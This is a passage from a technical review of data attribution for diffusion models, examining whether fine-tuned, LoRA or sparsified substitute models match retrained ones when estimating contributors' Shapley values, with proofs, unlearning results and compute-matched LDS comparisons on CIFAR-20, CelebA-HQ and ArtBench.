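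This bound is pessimistic. For A's score to be off by the full $2C$, every subset with A would have to be too high and every subset without A too low. For B's score to be off by as much, the same would have to be true of B, but a subset that contains only one of them cannot be both too high and too low.

A substitute's errors can change the ranking of contributors only if they depend on which contributors are in the subset. If the substitute's property is too low by the same amount on every subset, the positive and negative weights cancel the shift. If the error depends only on the number of contributors in the subset, every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Fine-tuning with a fixed $k$ gives small subsets more passes over their data, but any resulting error that depends only on subset size leaves the ranking unchanged.

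### Equal loss does not mean equal models

The proof of Proposition 1 has a gap. Lin and colleagues infer equal weights from equal loss "because $\ell$ is convex", but a convex loss can have many minima. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Contributor P supplies the input (1, 0) and contributor Q supplies (0, 1), both with target 1. Training on both examples gives the weights (1, 1).

Removing Q leaves only the loss on P's data, $(w_1-1)^2$, which is convex and smooth and does not depend on $w_2$. Retraining from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0). Fine-tuning from (1, 1) starts with a gradient of zero, so the weights never change, however large $k$ is. Both models have zero loss. But if the property is the prediction for Q's input, it is 0 after retraining and 1 after fine-tuning, although Proposition 1 with $G=0$ would give an error of zero.

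The step does hold for a strictly convex loss, which has at most one minimum. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, point out that further training and retraining are then equivalent, because the starting point does not affect where training ends. Assuming strict convexity therefore repairs the proof, but only by ruling out that any trace of the removed data survives further training.

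Strict convexity is a lot to ask of a large model. Lin and colleagues give linear regression as an example of their setting, and even there the loss is strictly convex only if the subset has at least as many independent examples as the model has weights. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, analyse linear regression with more weights than examples. Retraining finds the smallest set of weights that fits the remaining data:

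$$w_{\text{retrain}}=\arg\min_w\|w\|\quad\text{subject to fitting the remaining data}$$

Fine-tuning finds the fitting weights nearest to the finished model $w_o$:

$$w_{\text{fine-tune}}=\arg\min_w\|w-w_o\|\quad\text{subject to fitting the remaining data}$$

The finished model already fits the remaining data, so it is itself the nearest solution. It still fits the removed data perfectly, even when the removed and remaining data share features.

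*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves a similar result for nonlinear models. If a model fits every training example exactly, the gradient of the loss is zero on both the removed and the remaining data, so neither gradient descent on the remaining data nor gradient ascent on the removed data changes the model.

Diffusion models are in a better position, because they cannot fit their targets exactly. The same noisy image can come from many combinations of training image and noise, so a network can at best predict the average noise over those combinations, which depends on the whole training set. At the highest noise levels, the best guess at the hidden image is close to the mean of all the training images, and removing a contributor shifts that mean. Fine-tuning therefore has a nonzero gradient from the first step. The exceptions are weights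 used only for the removed data, such as the weights that encode a removed class's label in a model that generates images of a requested class. These get no gradient.

### How much of the trace survives

Experiments on classifiers show that fine-tuning can leave large traces of the removed data. Ding and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10. A retrained model got every image of that class wrong because it had never seen the label. Fine-tuning the original model on the other nine classes took about 3% of the retraining time, but the resulting model got only 8% of the removed class's images wrong.

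Longer fine-tuning can make a model forget more. In *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024), as fine-tuning went on, accuracy on a removed class fell and attacks that try to reconstruct training data from the model recovered less about the class. The two results are compatible if forgetting is gradual, so that the number of steps determines how much remains. Traces may also persist without showing in ordinary outputs. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models that have supposedly forgotten some content tend to recover it after fine-tuning on other, harmless data. This matters less for attribution, because a trace that does not affect the generated samples does not affect the property either.

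Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call the difference between training from the finished model and training from scratch the warm-start gap. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the gap grew as they removed more of the data. This is a problem for Shapley values because KernelSHAP often samples a single contributor. With 20 contributors, the substitute must then approximate the effect of removing the other 19.

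Whether traces spoil the scores depends on how evenly they persist. Take the invented example with two suppliers of flowers, A and B, and one of lorries, C. Suppose first that fine-tuning leaves a fraction $t$ of every removal undone, so that the measured property is $(1-t)\,v(S)+t\,v(D)$. KernelSHAP still forces the scores to add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, and each score becomes

$$(1-t)\,\phi_i+t\,\frac{v(D)-v(\emptyset)}{n}$$

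Suppose instead that fine-tuning completely erases the influence of A and B but leaves C's intact. A model fine-tuned on A alone then scores 15, as if C were still in the training data.

| Contributor | Retraining | Half of every trace stays | Only C's trace stays, in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.5 | 7.83 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | 5.83 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1.33 |

Traces that are even across contributors leave the ranking intact but move payments towards an equal split. An LDS test would not detect this shift, because it compares only ranks. Uneven traces are worse because they can also change the ranking. Contributor C falls from second place to last because the model retains so much of what it learned from the lorries that removing them seems to have no effect.

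Pruning does not obviously help with this. It may delete some traces, but the recovery training that follows uses the full dataset, including the data that later subsets leave out.

### A few hundred steps are not infinitely many

Proposition 1 holds in the limit of infinitely many fine-tuning steps, but Lin and colleagues used at most 1,000. They leave a bound for finite $k$ to future work. The inequality in their proof contains one, but it is too weak to be useful. With 1,000 steps and the original CIFAR-20 training's learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the excess loss can be up to five times the squared distance between the starting and the best weights. If each of the 19.8 million weights had to move by 0.01, the bound would be about 9,900. A network that always predicts zero noise has a loss of only 3,072 on these images, one for each of their 32 × 32 × 3 numbers. The inequality also assumes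 plain gradient descent on the whole subset, whereas the experiments used Adam on small batches.

Bae and colleagues note that for simple quadratic losses, stopping fine-tuning early acts much like adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ for moving away from the original model's parameters $\theta^*$. Short fine-tuning therefore also biases the result toward the original model, whichever contributors the analyst removed.

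This can change rankings even where the loss has a single minimum and no trace could survive full training. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a strongly convex classifier on small pictures of clothing. They ranked training examples by the effect of one gradient step on each, and again by how the optimum would shift if the example were given slightly more weight. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, and five steps gave much the same ranking as one. Convexity therefore guarantees little about how well short fine-tuning agrees with retraining, although in Lin and colleagues' experiments that agreement generally improved with more steps.

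More steps are not always better, however, because the retrained models in these experiments also stop well short of any guaranteed optimum. A substitute trained indefinitely on a small subset could overshoot the retrained model by memorising the subset more thoroughly.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Fine-tuning can also be a measurement in its own right. Wei and colleagues consider an analyst who has only the training data and a finished model, perhaps downloaded from a public site, and cannot rerun the training. This analyst cannot go back to find out what an example contributed. But it is still possible to measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example, by training it further with and without that example. If $g$ is the model output of interest and $\theta_{+D}$ the finished model after further training on $D$, the sensitivity to example $i$ is

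$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\big[g(\theta_{+D\setminus\{i\}})-g(\theta_{+D})\big]$$

Most networks have not fully converged when training stops, so further training changes them even when no data is removed. The second term subtracts this change, using a control run on all the data. The expectation averages over the random order of the training examples. Wei and colleagues used 100 random seeds and found that 10 or 20 give most of the benefit of averaging.

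Sensitivity and contribution can be completely different. In the example of P and Q, the model predicts 1 for Q's input only because Q supplied the data, so Q's contribution is 1. But further training without Q does not change the prediction, so the sensitivity is 0.

The argument for sensitivity is that further training tests the model people will actually use, whereas each retraining run produces a different model and so provides information about the training algorithm. But sensitivity seems a poor basis for paying artists. An artist whose paintings had an early and lasting influence on the model would earn nothing, because that influence is hard to undo. Wei and colleagues don't propose sensitivity for that purpose, and they accept retraining as the standard wherever the training algorithm is available. Their main experiments test how well gradient methods predict the result of further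 training on single examples, so they don't measure how far the results of further training differ from those of retraining for whole groups of examples.

Li and colleagues define an influence by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to the data, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. Two methods that differ in any of these can disagree even when both are exact. A disagreement is an approximation error only when all three match. Fine-tuning and retraining on a subset share the first two choices but differ in the third, so a fine-tuning score can measure sensitivity exactly and still be a poor estimate of contribution.

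Lin and colleagues want to credit contributors, and they have the training code and data. They use fine-tuning to save compute, and for their purpose the retrained model is the right thing to check it against.

### When a biased substitute is still the better choice

A substitute with some error can still give better scores than retraining, because the same budget pays for more subsets. The following model is only an illustration of this trade-off. Suppose the expected squared error of a contributor's score is

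$$\text{squared error}=b^2+\frac{s^2c}{B}$$

Here $b$ is the substitution error, the part that would remain even if the analyst evaluated every possible subset. The sampling variance per subset is $s^2$, the compute per subset is $c$, and $B$ is now the compute budget, with both $c$ and $B$ measured in retrainings. The budget allows $M=B/c$ subsets, and the sampling variance falls in proportion to $1/M$, as in the variant of KernelSHAP that Covert and Lee analysed.

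Retraining has no substitution error and costs $c_r$ per subset, while the substitute costs $c_p$. With equal $s^2$, retraining is more accurate when

$$\frac{s^2c_r}{B}<b^2+\frac{s^2c_p}{B}$$

Solving for $B$ gives the budget above which retraining wins:

$$B^*=\frac{s^2(c_r-c_p)}{b^2}$$

By definition $c_r=1$, and the CIFAR-20 running times give $c_p=18.4/98.2=0.187$ for sparsified fine-tuning. Nobody has measured $b$ and $s$ in this form, so we assume $b^2=0.01s^2$, which makes the substitution error one tenth of the standard deviation from a single subset. Then $B^*=0.813/0.01$, or about 81 retraining units.

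| Budget (retraining units) | Subsets by retraining | Squared error (in $s^2$) | Subsets by substitute | Squared error (in $s^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.050 | 107 | 0.019 |
| 81 | 81 | 0.012 | 435 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.005 | 1,070 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.002 | 2,674 | 0.010 |

With 20 units, the substitute's error is less than half that of retraining. Beyond the crossover, giving the substitute more units barely reduces its error, because that error cannot fall below 0.01.

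The crossover $B^*$ depends far more on the substitute's accuracy than on its speed. If the substitute took no time, $B^*$ would rise only from 81 to 100. Halving $b$ would raise it to 325, and doubling $b$ would cut it to 20. This suggests that very short fine-tuning saves too little time on CIFAR-20 to justify the lost accuracy, since generating images takes most of the time. Another 1,000 steps would add about 4.4 minutes, or 0.045 units, per subset. At a budget of 81 units, the extra steps are worthwhile if they reduce $b^2$ by more than about 5.5%.

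The sampling variance need not be the same for both methods. It includes the luck of which subsets the analyst draws, the retraining noise, and the noise from generating a limited number of images. Fine-tuned models all start from the same weights, so they may vary less between random seeds. On the other hand, if traces shrink the differences between subsets by half while the generation noise stays the same, scaling the scores back up multiplies the variance of that noise by four. With separate variances $s_r^2$ and $s_p^2$, the crossover becomes

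$$B^*=\frac{s_r^2c_r-s_p^2c_p}{b^2}$$

If the substitute's variance is three times that of retraining and $b^2$ is still $0.01s_r^2$, the crossover $B^*$ falls from 81 to 44 units. If the variance is more than 5.3 times that of retraining, $B^*$ is negative and retraining has the lower error at every budget, because using more subsets doesn't make up for the substitute's extra noise.

Lin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-20 hint at such a difference. When each method used 100 subsets, Shapley values from retraining had an LDS of 44% to 51%, depending on the size of the test subsets, and those from sparsified fine-tuning had an LDS of −11% to 8%. With 500 subsets, the LDS was 66% to 72% for retraining and 51% to 61% for sparsified fine-tuning. A fixed substitution error would lower the LDS about as much at 500 subsets as at 100, so it cannot explain why the gap narrowed so much. Either the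 substitute's sampling variance was considerably larger than retraining's, or its first 100 subsets were an unlucky draw.

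## Do the substitute models match retrained ones?

The most direct way to test a substitute is to choose a subset of contributors, produce one model by retraining and another with the substitute, and compare the two. This test needs no attribution scores, so it measures substitution error without subset-sampling error. Lin and colleagues ran such tests on sparsified fine-tuning, and Lu and colleagues later ran others.

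### Agreement and the number of steps

Lin and colleagues sampled 100 subsets as KernelSHAP does. For each subset, they retrained a model and also ran sparsified fine-tuning for varying numbers of steps. The Pearson correlation between the properties of the retrained and substitute models generally rose with the number of steps. The researchers chose correlation because it ignores a constant shift, such as every substitute model scoring too high by the same amount. Proposition 1 allows such a shift because it only limits the size of the error.

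They then estimated Shapley values from 500 subsets, once by retraining and once by sparsified fine-tuning. The two sets of estimates also tended to agree better with more steps. This comparison is closer to what an analyst needs, but it includes error from sampling the subsets. If both estimates used the same 500 subsets, the sampling error would push them in the same direction and make them look more alike.

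Runtime rose linearly with the number of steps. Doubling the steps would add about 24% to the time per subset on CIFAR-20 and up to 48% on CelebA-HQ. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) found the same trade-off with a method that trains a fresh network on the remaining data for a few passes and then adjusts the original model to imitate that network's outputs. More passes bring the result closer to a retrained model but take longer.

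A high correlation over KernelSHAP's subsets can overstate how well a substitute matches retraining, because the CIFAR-20 subsets range from one class to 19. Models trained on more classes probably have higher Inception Scores, so a substitute that reflected only the number of classes could still correlate well with retraining, even though it would give every contributor the same score. Computing the correlation among subsets of equal size would be a stricter test.

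### Comparing the generated images

Lin and colleagues also compared the images themselves. For each of 100 CIFAR-20 subsets, they computed the FID between samples from the retrained model and samples from a substitute. Besides fine-tuning, they tried two methods from unlearning research, each with and without pruning:

| Method | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.1 ± 10.9 | 25.5 ± 10.5 |
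| Influence unlearning | 67.7 ± 15.9 | 101.3 ± 32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 145.2 ± 15.4 | 185.9 ± 45.7 |

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the removed data:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}(\theta)$$

Influence unlearning tries to jump to the retrained weights in one step. If the original model $\theta^*$ minimises the total loss, the gradients from the removed and the remaining data cancel out. The gradient of the remaining loss is therefore $-\nabla L_{\text{removed}}(\theta^*)$. Newton's method, which finds the minimum of a quadratic function in a single step, then gives

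$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*+H_{\text{remaining}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}(\theta^*)$$

where $H_{\text{remaining}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and two contributors supply the numbers 0 and 1. The loss is $w^2+(w-1)^2$, so the full model has $w=0.5$. Retraining without the second contributor gives $w=0$. Influence unlearning also gives exactly 0, since the removed contributor's gradient is −1 and the second derivative of the remaining loss is 2. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks $w$ by a fifth at each step and reaches 0.006 after 20 steps. Gradient ascent at the same rate gets close to the right answer after four steps, at −0.04, but its updates don't stop there, and $w$ is about −18 after 20 steps.

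A diffusion model uses the same weights to remove noise from every image, so raising the loss on some photographs damages its ability to produce any photograph. *ReTrack* (2025) reports that gradient ascent (called NegGrad in the paper) seriously degraded Stable Diffusion's images, although each run had only one training image to remove and lasted 30 steps. KernelSHAP's subsets often require removing most of the data. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) warns that an update can ruin a model's predictions on removed data without bringing the model closer to the retrained one.

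Influence unlearning fails for different reasons. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so the formula is reliable only for small changes to the data, and removing 19 of 20 classes is a large one. Any practical version must also approximate the matrix in the formula. Inverting that approximation magnifies its errors in directions where the loss is nearly flat, which can leave the weights far from those of a retrained model.

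More surprisingly, pruning brought fine-tuning closer to retraining, even though the retrained models have the full-size network. Pruning may have removed some traces of the excluded classes, or the extra training afterwards may have improved the images. These results can't separate the two explanations.

Lin and colleagues describe the ± figures as 95% confidence intervals. If they are, the FID for sparsified fine-tuning has a standard deviation of about 54 across subsets, twice its mean, and a few subsets must match very badly. If the figures are standard deviations, the match is much more even across subsets. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 17.6 between the two kinds of fine-tuning.

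It is unclear how good an FID of 25.5 is, because the table doesn't compare two models retrained on the same subset. Some of the 25.5 is unavoidable, since even two batches of images from one model have an FID above zero.

### The floor set by a second retraining run

Retraining twice on the same subset with different random seeds gives two models with slightly different properties, and neither is the correct one. A substitute therefore matches well enough if it differs from a retrained model by no more than a second retrained model does.

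In unlearning research, matching retrained models is part of the definition of success. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) requires the distribution of unlearned models to be nearly indistinguishable from that of retrained models, and *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning by the same comparison. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) measures the match for classifiers by producing 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models and comparing histograms of their outputs on each image. Retraining Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-20 model 100 times for one subset would take almost seven days on one GPU.

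Lu and colleagues made a cheaper comparison. They took 100 subsets from KernelSHAP's distribution and measured how far sparsified fine-tuning was from retraining on each. They also compared independent retraining runs with different seeds on the same subsets. Their error measure is the root-mean-square difference in the property, divided by the property's range:

$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\tilde v(S_j)-v(S_j)\big)^2}}{\max_j v(S_j)-\min_j v(S_j)}$$

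Here $\tilde v(S_j)$ is the property of the substitute model. The last column below is an estimate of how much error remains after subtracting the seed noise:

| Dataset | Second retraining run | Sparsified fine-tuning | Ratio | Error beyond seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| ArtBench | 0.082 | 0.166 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Fashion-Product | 0.116 | 0.296 | 2.6 | 0.27 |

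The estimate assumes that fine-tuned models vary between seeds as much as retrained ones. The squares of independent errors add, so the estimate for CIFAR-20 is $\sqrt{0.150^2-0.053^2}=0.14$. The assumption matters little, because the estimates for the three datasets would be 0.15, 0.16 and 0.28 if fine-tuned models did not vary at all. So most of the substitute's error is not seed noise. Lu and colleagues' own training-free method came closer to retraining on all three datasets.

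A substitute's error could in principle be smaller than the difference between two retraining runs, because that difference contains the noise of both. A method that predicted the average over many runs would have an error $\sqrt2$ times smaller, or 0.037 on CIFAR-20.

Individual images match better than the properties do. Lu and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise and measured LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed with a neural network. On CIFAR-20, the distance was 0.098 between retraining runs and 0.129 between sparsified fine-tuning and retraining. That is only 1.3 times as much, and the ratios for ArtBench and Fashion-Product were 1.4 and 1.3. Individual images probably match better because random differences between retraining runs change each image in a different way and mostly average out over a large batch, while a substitute that makes every image slightly worse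 shifts the average.

One baseline for judging an error of 15% of the range is a substitute that ignores the subset and always returns the average property. Its NRMSE would be about 0.2 if the 100 values followed a bell curve, 0.29 if they were evenly spread, and 0.5 if half of them lay at each extreme. Sparsified fine-tuning does better than this baseline on CIFAR-20 and ArtBench. On Fashion-Product, its NRMSE of 0.296 may be no better than the baseline's, unless a large part of the error is a constant shift.

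The settings may have made these errors larger than they would be in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Lu and colleagues removed 71% of the CIFAR-20 network's weights, compared with 45% in the earlier work. They also describe the fine-tuning as both 1,000 steps and 50 passes over the data. With batches of 256 images, these are equal only for subsets of about half the 10,000 images. If they trained for 50 passes, a model fine-tuned on a single class got only about 100 steps and may have stayed close to the full model.

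### Which errors change the scores

Neither correlation nor NRMSE shows whether the errors matter for attribution. In the invented example of flowers and lorries, suppose the values for the empty and the full set are correct, but a substitute makes errors on the six subsets in between:

| Error | NRMSE | Correlation with retraining | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
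| 2 too high on all six subsets | 0.18 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 too high on the three subsets without A | 0.13 | 0.96 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 5.67 |

The constant shift has the larger NRMSE but leaves every Shapley value unchanged. The error that depends on A has a smaller NRMSE and a correlation of 0.96, but it moves A from first place to joint last. A substitute model would produce errors like this if it kept stronger traces of some removed data than of others.

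Plain fine-tuning seems to make errors of this harmful kind. Leave-one-out scores on CIFAR-20 use only the 20 subsets that lack a single class, and a constant shift on those subsets would change all 20 scores equally. Yet Lin and colleagues' leave-one-out scores had an LDS of −66% with plain fine-tuning at $\alpha$ = 0.5, compared with 31% with retraining and 27% with sparsified fine-tuning. Random noise would tend to pull the LDS towards zero, so a strongly negative value suggests a systematic error.

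A constant shift can still cause some error in the scores when the analyst samples only a few subsets. If the shift affects the sampled subsets but not $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$, the regression tends to attribute it to the contributors who happen to appear most often. Sampling each subset together with its complement prevents this, because every contributor then appears in exactly half of the sampled subsets. Lin and colleagues' formula takes $v(D)$ from the original full-size model, so a shift caused by pruning could have added noise to their scores. This might partly explain why sparsified fine-tuning did so badly on CIFAR-20 with only 100 subsets.

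### The missing test of LoRA

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report a direct comparison between LoRA as a substitute and retraining. Lin and colleagues report only LoRA's runtime and the LDS of the resulting scores. Lu and colleagues' Fashion-Product experiment uses LoRA as the reference, not as a substitute.

Their ArtBench result may accidentally compare a LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one. The substitute was probably a pruned adapter, because its reported parameter counts exactly match those of the adapter in the earlier paper. If the reference was a fully fine-tuned model, as their paper states, some of the 0.166 error comes from using LoRA and not from pruning or short training.

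Later work on LoRA tests other things, such as classification accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier of unsafe prompts with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using 15 seeds for each. With a well-chosen learning rate for each method, average accuracy was 84.45% for LoRA and 84.07% for full fine-tuning. Similar accuracy on one dataset does not show that LoRA would reproduce how retrained models change from one training subset to another. A better learning rate also cut the standard deviation of LoRA's accuracy across seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 percentage points, which suggests that a poor one could add a lot of noise to attribution scores.

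*Daunce* (2025) uses LoRA to train many slightly perturbed versions of a language model for attribution. It checks the final scores by removing the top-ranked training examples and measuring how much performance drops, but this doesn't check the adapters used to compute those scores.

There seems to be no published comparison of LoRA adapters with models retrained from scratch on the same subsets. Lin and colleagues already measured the property of 500 retrained models and 500 LoRA models on both CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ, so the comparison would require no further training if the two sets of runs used the same subsets.

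## Attribution accuracy at equal compute: the main comparison

Comparing final attribution scores is the only way to tell whether a substitute's extra subsets make up for its lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared retraining, fine-tuning, LoRA and sparsified fine-tuning this way, and concluded that sparsified fine-tuning gives the best LDS for a given amount of compute. Their results support this for most of CIFAR-20, but much less clearly elsewhere.

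### The experiment

The 20 classes of CIFAR-20 come from four broader categories: large carnivores, flowers, household electrical devices and one group of vehicles. On all three datasets, the researchers estimated Shapley values with KernelSHAP, using retraining and then each substitute (apart from LoRA on ArtBench). They used 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 subsets on CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ, and 1,000 on ArtBench.

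The evaluation tested the attribution scores on 100 retrained models for each subset size, $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On CIFAR-20, these subsets contain 5, 10 and 15 classes. Each LDS is an average over three random initialisations, with a 95% confidence interval.

### Equal numbers of subsets

With 500 subsets for CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ and 1,000 for ArtBench, the LDS in percent was:

| Dataset | Method | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
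|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | Retraining | 65.9 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 2.1 | 72.1 ± 4.8 |
| | Sparsified fine-tuning | 51.2 ± 3.4 | 61.5 ± 2.3 | 59.2 ± 4.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 39.6 ± 3.0 | 38.5 ± 4.6 |
| | LoRA | 61.6 ± 7.4 | 30.9 ± 1.1 | 35.2 ± 8.1 |
| CelebA-HQ | Retraining | 31.5 ± 5.6 | 28.6 ± 3.9 | 32.3 ± 2.1 |
| | Sparsified fine-tuning | 10.1 ± 5.3 | 26.3 ± 3.4 | 24.1 ± 1.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 13.9 ± 3.9 | 13.8 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 3.8 |
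| | LoRA | 31.1 ± 7.7 | 22.4 ± 0.8 | 14.6 ± 2.3 |
| ArtBench | Retraining | 53.3 ± 6.8 | 52.3 ± 2.3 | 23.8 ± 14.1 |
| | Sparsified fine-tuning | 51.2 ± 7.5 | 51.6 ± 3.2 | 33.8 ± 6.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 52.8 ± 3.6 | 61.4 ± 2.0 | 32.2 ± 10.9 |

The paper contradicts itself about the last two rows: elsewhere it credits the scores of 52.8, 61.4 and 32.2 to sparsified fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-20, retraining gives the best scores at every size. Sparsified fine-tuning scores 9 to 15 points lower than retraining, and plain fine-tuning scores 31 to 45 points lower. LoRA is within about 4 points of retraining at $\alpha$ = 0.25 but is 40 points below it at $\alpha$ = 0.5.

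The CelebA-HQ scores are low for every method, including retraining. In the early draft of the paper, the researchers said this was because the models differed little in diversity, and suggested that accurate Shapley values might take more data.

On ArtBench, both substitutes do about as well as retraining or better. Retraining also gives noisy scores, since each model's property is estimated from only 50 ratings, and fine-tuned models may vary less by chance. If so, fine-tuning may have reduced sampling error by more than the error it added by standing in for retraining, but the published results do not separate the two errors.

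### How much an LDS varies by chance

The confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they reflect three random initialisations but not variation in the draw of subsets. With retraining on CIFAR-20, the LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.5 was 48.8% from 100 subsets and 39.6% from 200. Doubling the number of subsets should not lower the LDS on average, so chance must be able to move it by about ten points, several times the reported intervals of two or three. On CelebA-HQ, the LDS of sparsified fine-tuning at $\alpha$ = 0.75 was 29.4% with 200 subsets, 9.5% with 300 and 24.1% with 500.

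The small number of contributors adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that the property is simply the sum of a true effect $w_i$ for each contributor in the subset. When all subsets have the same size, and each is equally likely,

$$\text{corr}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ \sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big)=\text{corr}(\phi,w)$$

The LDS uses ranks, but it behaves much like this ordinary correlation. On CIFAR-20 it therefore measures how well 20 estimated scores match 20 true effects, however many test subsets the researchers retrain on. If the scores were shuffled randomly among the classes, the correlation would average zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, so meaningless scores could easily have an LDS of 20% or −20%. The same formula gives standard deviations of about 14 points for the 50 celebrities and 6 for the 258 artists. Noise in the property and interactions between contributors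 limit how high or low any LDS can go, which shrinks these figures somewhat.

By this standard, the CIFAR-20 results of 8% for TRAK and 11% for D-TRAK are indistinguishable from those of random scores. An LDS of 61.5% is well outside the random range. However, a ten-point difference between two substitutes is weak evidence unless it recurs across datasets or numbers of subsets.

### CIFAR-20 at equal compute

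The measured running times give each subset a price. On CIFAR-20, retraining costs 1 unit per subset, fine-tuning 0.254, LoRA 0.236 and sparsified fine-tuning 0.187. The next table shows the LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.5 for each published number of subsets, with the cost in retraining units in brackets:

| Subsets | Retraining | Fine-tuning | LoRA | Sparsified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.8 (100) | 13.6* (25) | 29.9 (24) | −5.4 (19) |
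| 200 | 39.6 (200) | 40.0* (51) | 41.4 (47) | 38.0 (37) |
| 300 | 57.2 (300) | 28.9* (76) | 41.3 (71) | 47.7 (56) |
| 400 | 66.8 (400) | 24.6* (102) | 34.2 (95) | 63.6 (75) |
| 500 | 70.6 (500) | 39.6 (127) | 30.9 (118) | 61.5 (94) |

The paper prints the entries with an asterisk at both $\alpha$ = 0.25 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, probably by mistake.

A budget of 100 units makes the best comparison, because every method has a published result close to it:

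| Method | Subsets for 100 units | Nearest published count (cost) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100 | 100 (100) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 393 | 400 (102) | 24.6 | 24.6* | 46.9 |
| LoRA | 423 | 400 (95) | 51.6 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 535 | 500 (94) | 51.2 | 61.5 | 59.2 |

Sparsified fine-tuning beats retraining by 7, 13 and 8 points at the three sizes. Each lead alone could be due to chance, but sparsified fine-tuning also leads with 400 subsets, which take only 75 units of compute and give 54.9%, 63.6% and 59.7%. These results are not fully independent, because the larger sample may include the smaller one and the same scores are tested at all three sizes. Even so, the evidence favours sparsified fine-tuning over retraining at this budget.

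Plain fine-tuning has no such advantage over retraining, even though it is almost four times as fast per subset. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the figure for 400 subsets is doubtful, but even with 500 subsets, which take 127 units of compute, its LDS is only 39.6%. Saving compute on each subset is therefore not enough to make a substitute worthwhile.

Another measure of the saving is how much retraining would reach the same LDS. By linear interpolation between the published counts, retraining would need about 217 subsets at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 344 at $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 283 at $\alpha$ = 0.75 to match 500 subsets of sparsified fine-tuning. Those 500 subsets use 94 units of compute, so the saving is a factor of 2.3 to 3.7. This is less than the 5.3-fold saving per subset, because each sparsified run improves the scores by less than a retraining run does. These estimates are rough because the curves are uneven.

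With 400 subsets, retraining reaches an LDS of 62.7%, 66.8% and 70.6%, above every published result for sparsified fine-tuning. The LDS of sparsified fine-tuning stops rising between 400 and 500 subsets at all three sizes. These results are consistent with retraining overtaking sparsified fine-tuning at a large enough compute budget, but the same 400 units of compute would cover about 2,140 sparsified runs, and nobody has published scores from that many. It is therefore unclear whether the LDS of sparsified fine-tuning would rise further with more subsets.

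### CelebA-HQ and ArtBench at equal compute

Sparsified fine-tuning is more than ten times as fast as retraining on CelebA-HQ, so 100 units would pay for over 1,000 subsets. The published results stop at 500:

| Method | Subsets for 100 units | Published count used (cost) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100 | 100 (100) | 3.5 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 539 | 500 (93) | 13.9 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
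| LoRA | 745 | 500 (67), below budget | 31.1 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 1,048 | 500 (48), below budget | 10.1 | 26.3 | 24.1 |

Sparsified fine-tuning scored 3 to 7 points higher than retraining while using about half the compute. These differences are small compared with the fluctuations in these curves, so it is safer to conclude that sparsified fine-tuning did about as well with less compute. It did nearly as well with 100 subsets, scoring 10.0%, 20.7% and 16.1% with just under 10 units of compute.

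The table is unfair to sparsified fine-tuning, which uses the least compute of the four methods. All three substitutes have results near 48 units, which would pay for about 257 fine-tuned subsets, 355 LoRA subsets or 500 sparsified ones. The ranges below give the results at the published counts on either side:

| Method | Published counts | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 200 and 300 | 2.8 to 12.3 | 9.3 to 12.2 | −12.1 to 1.9 |
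| LoRA | 300 and 400 | 26.2 to 27.2 | 14.0 to 21.1 | −1.9 to 9.0 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 500 | 10.1 | 26.3 | 24.1 |

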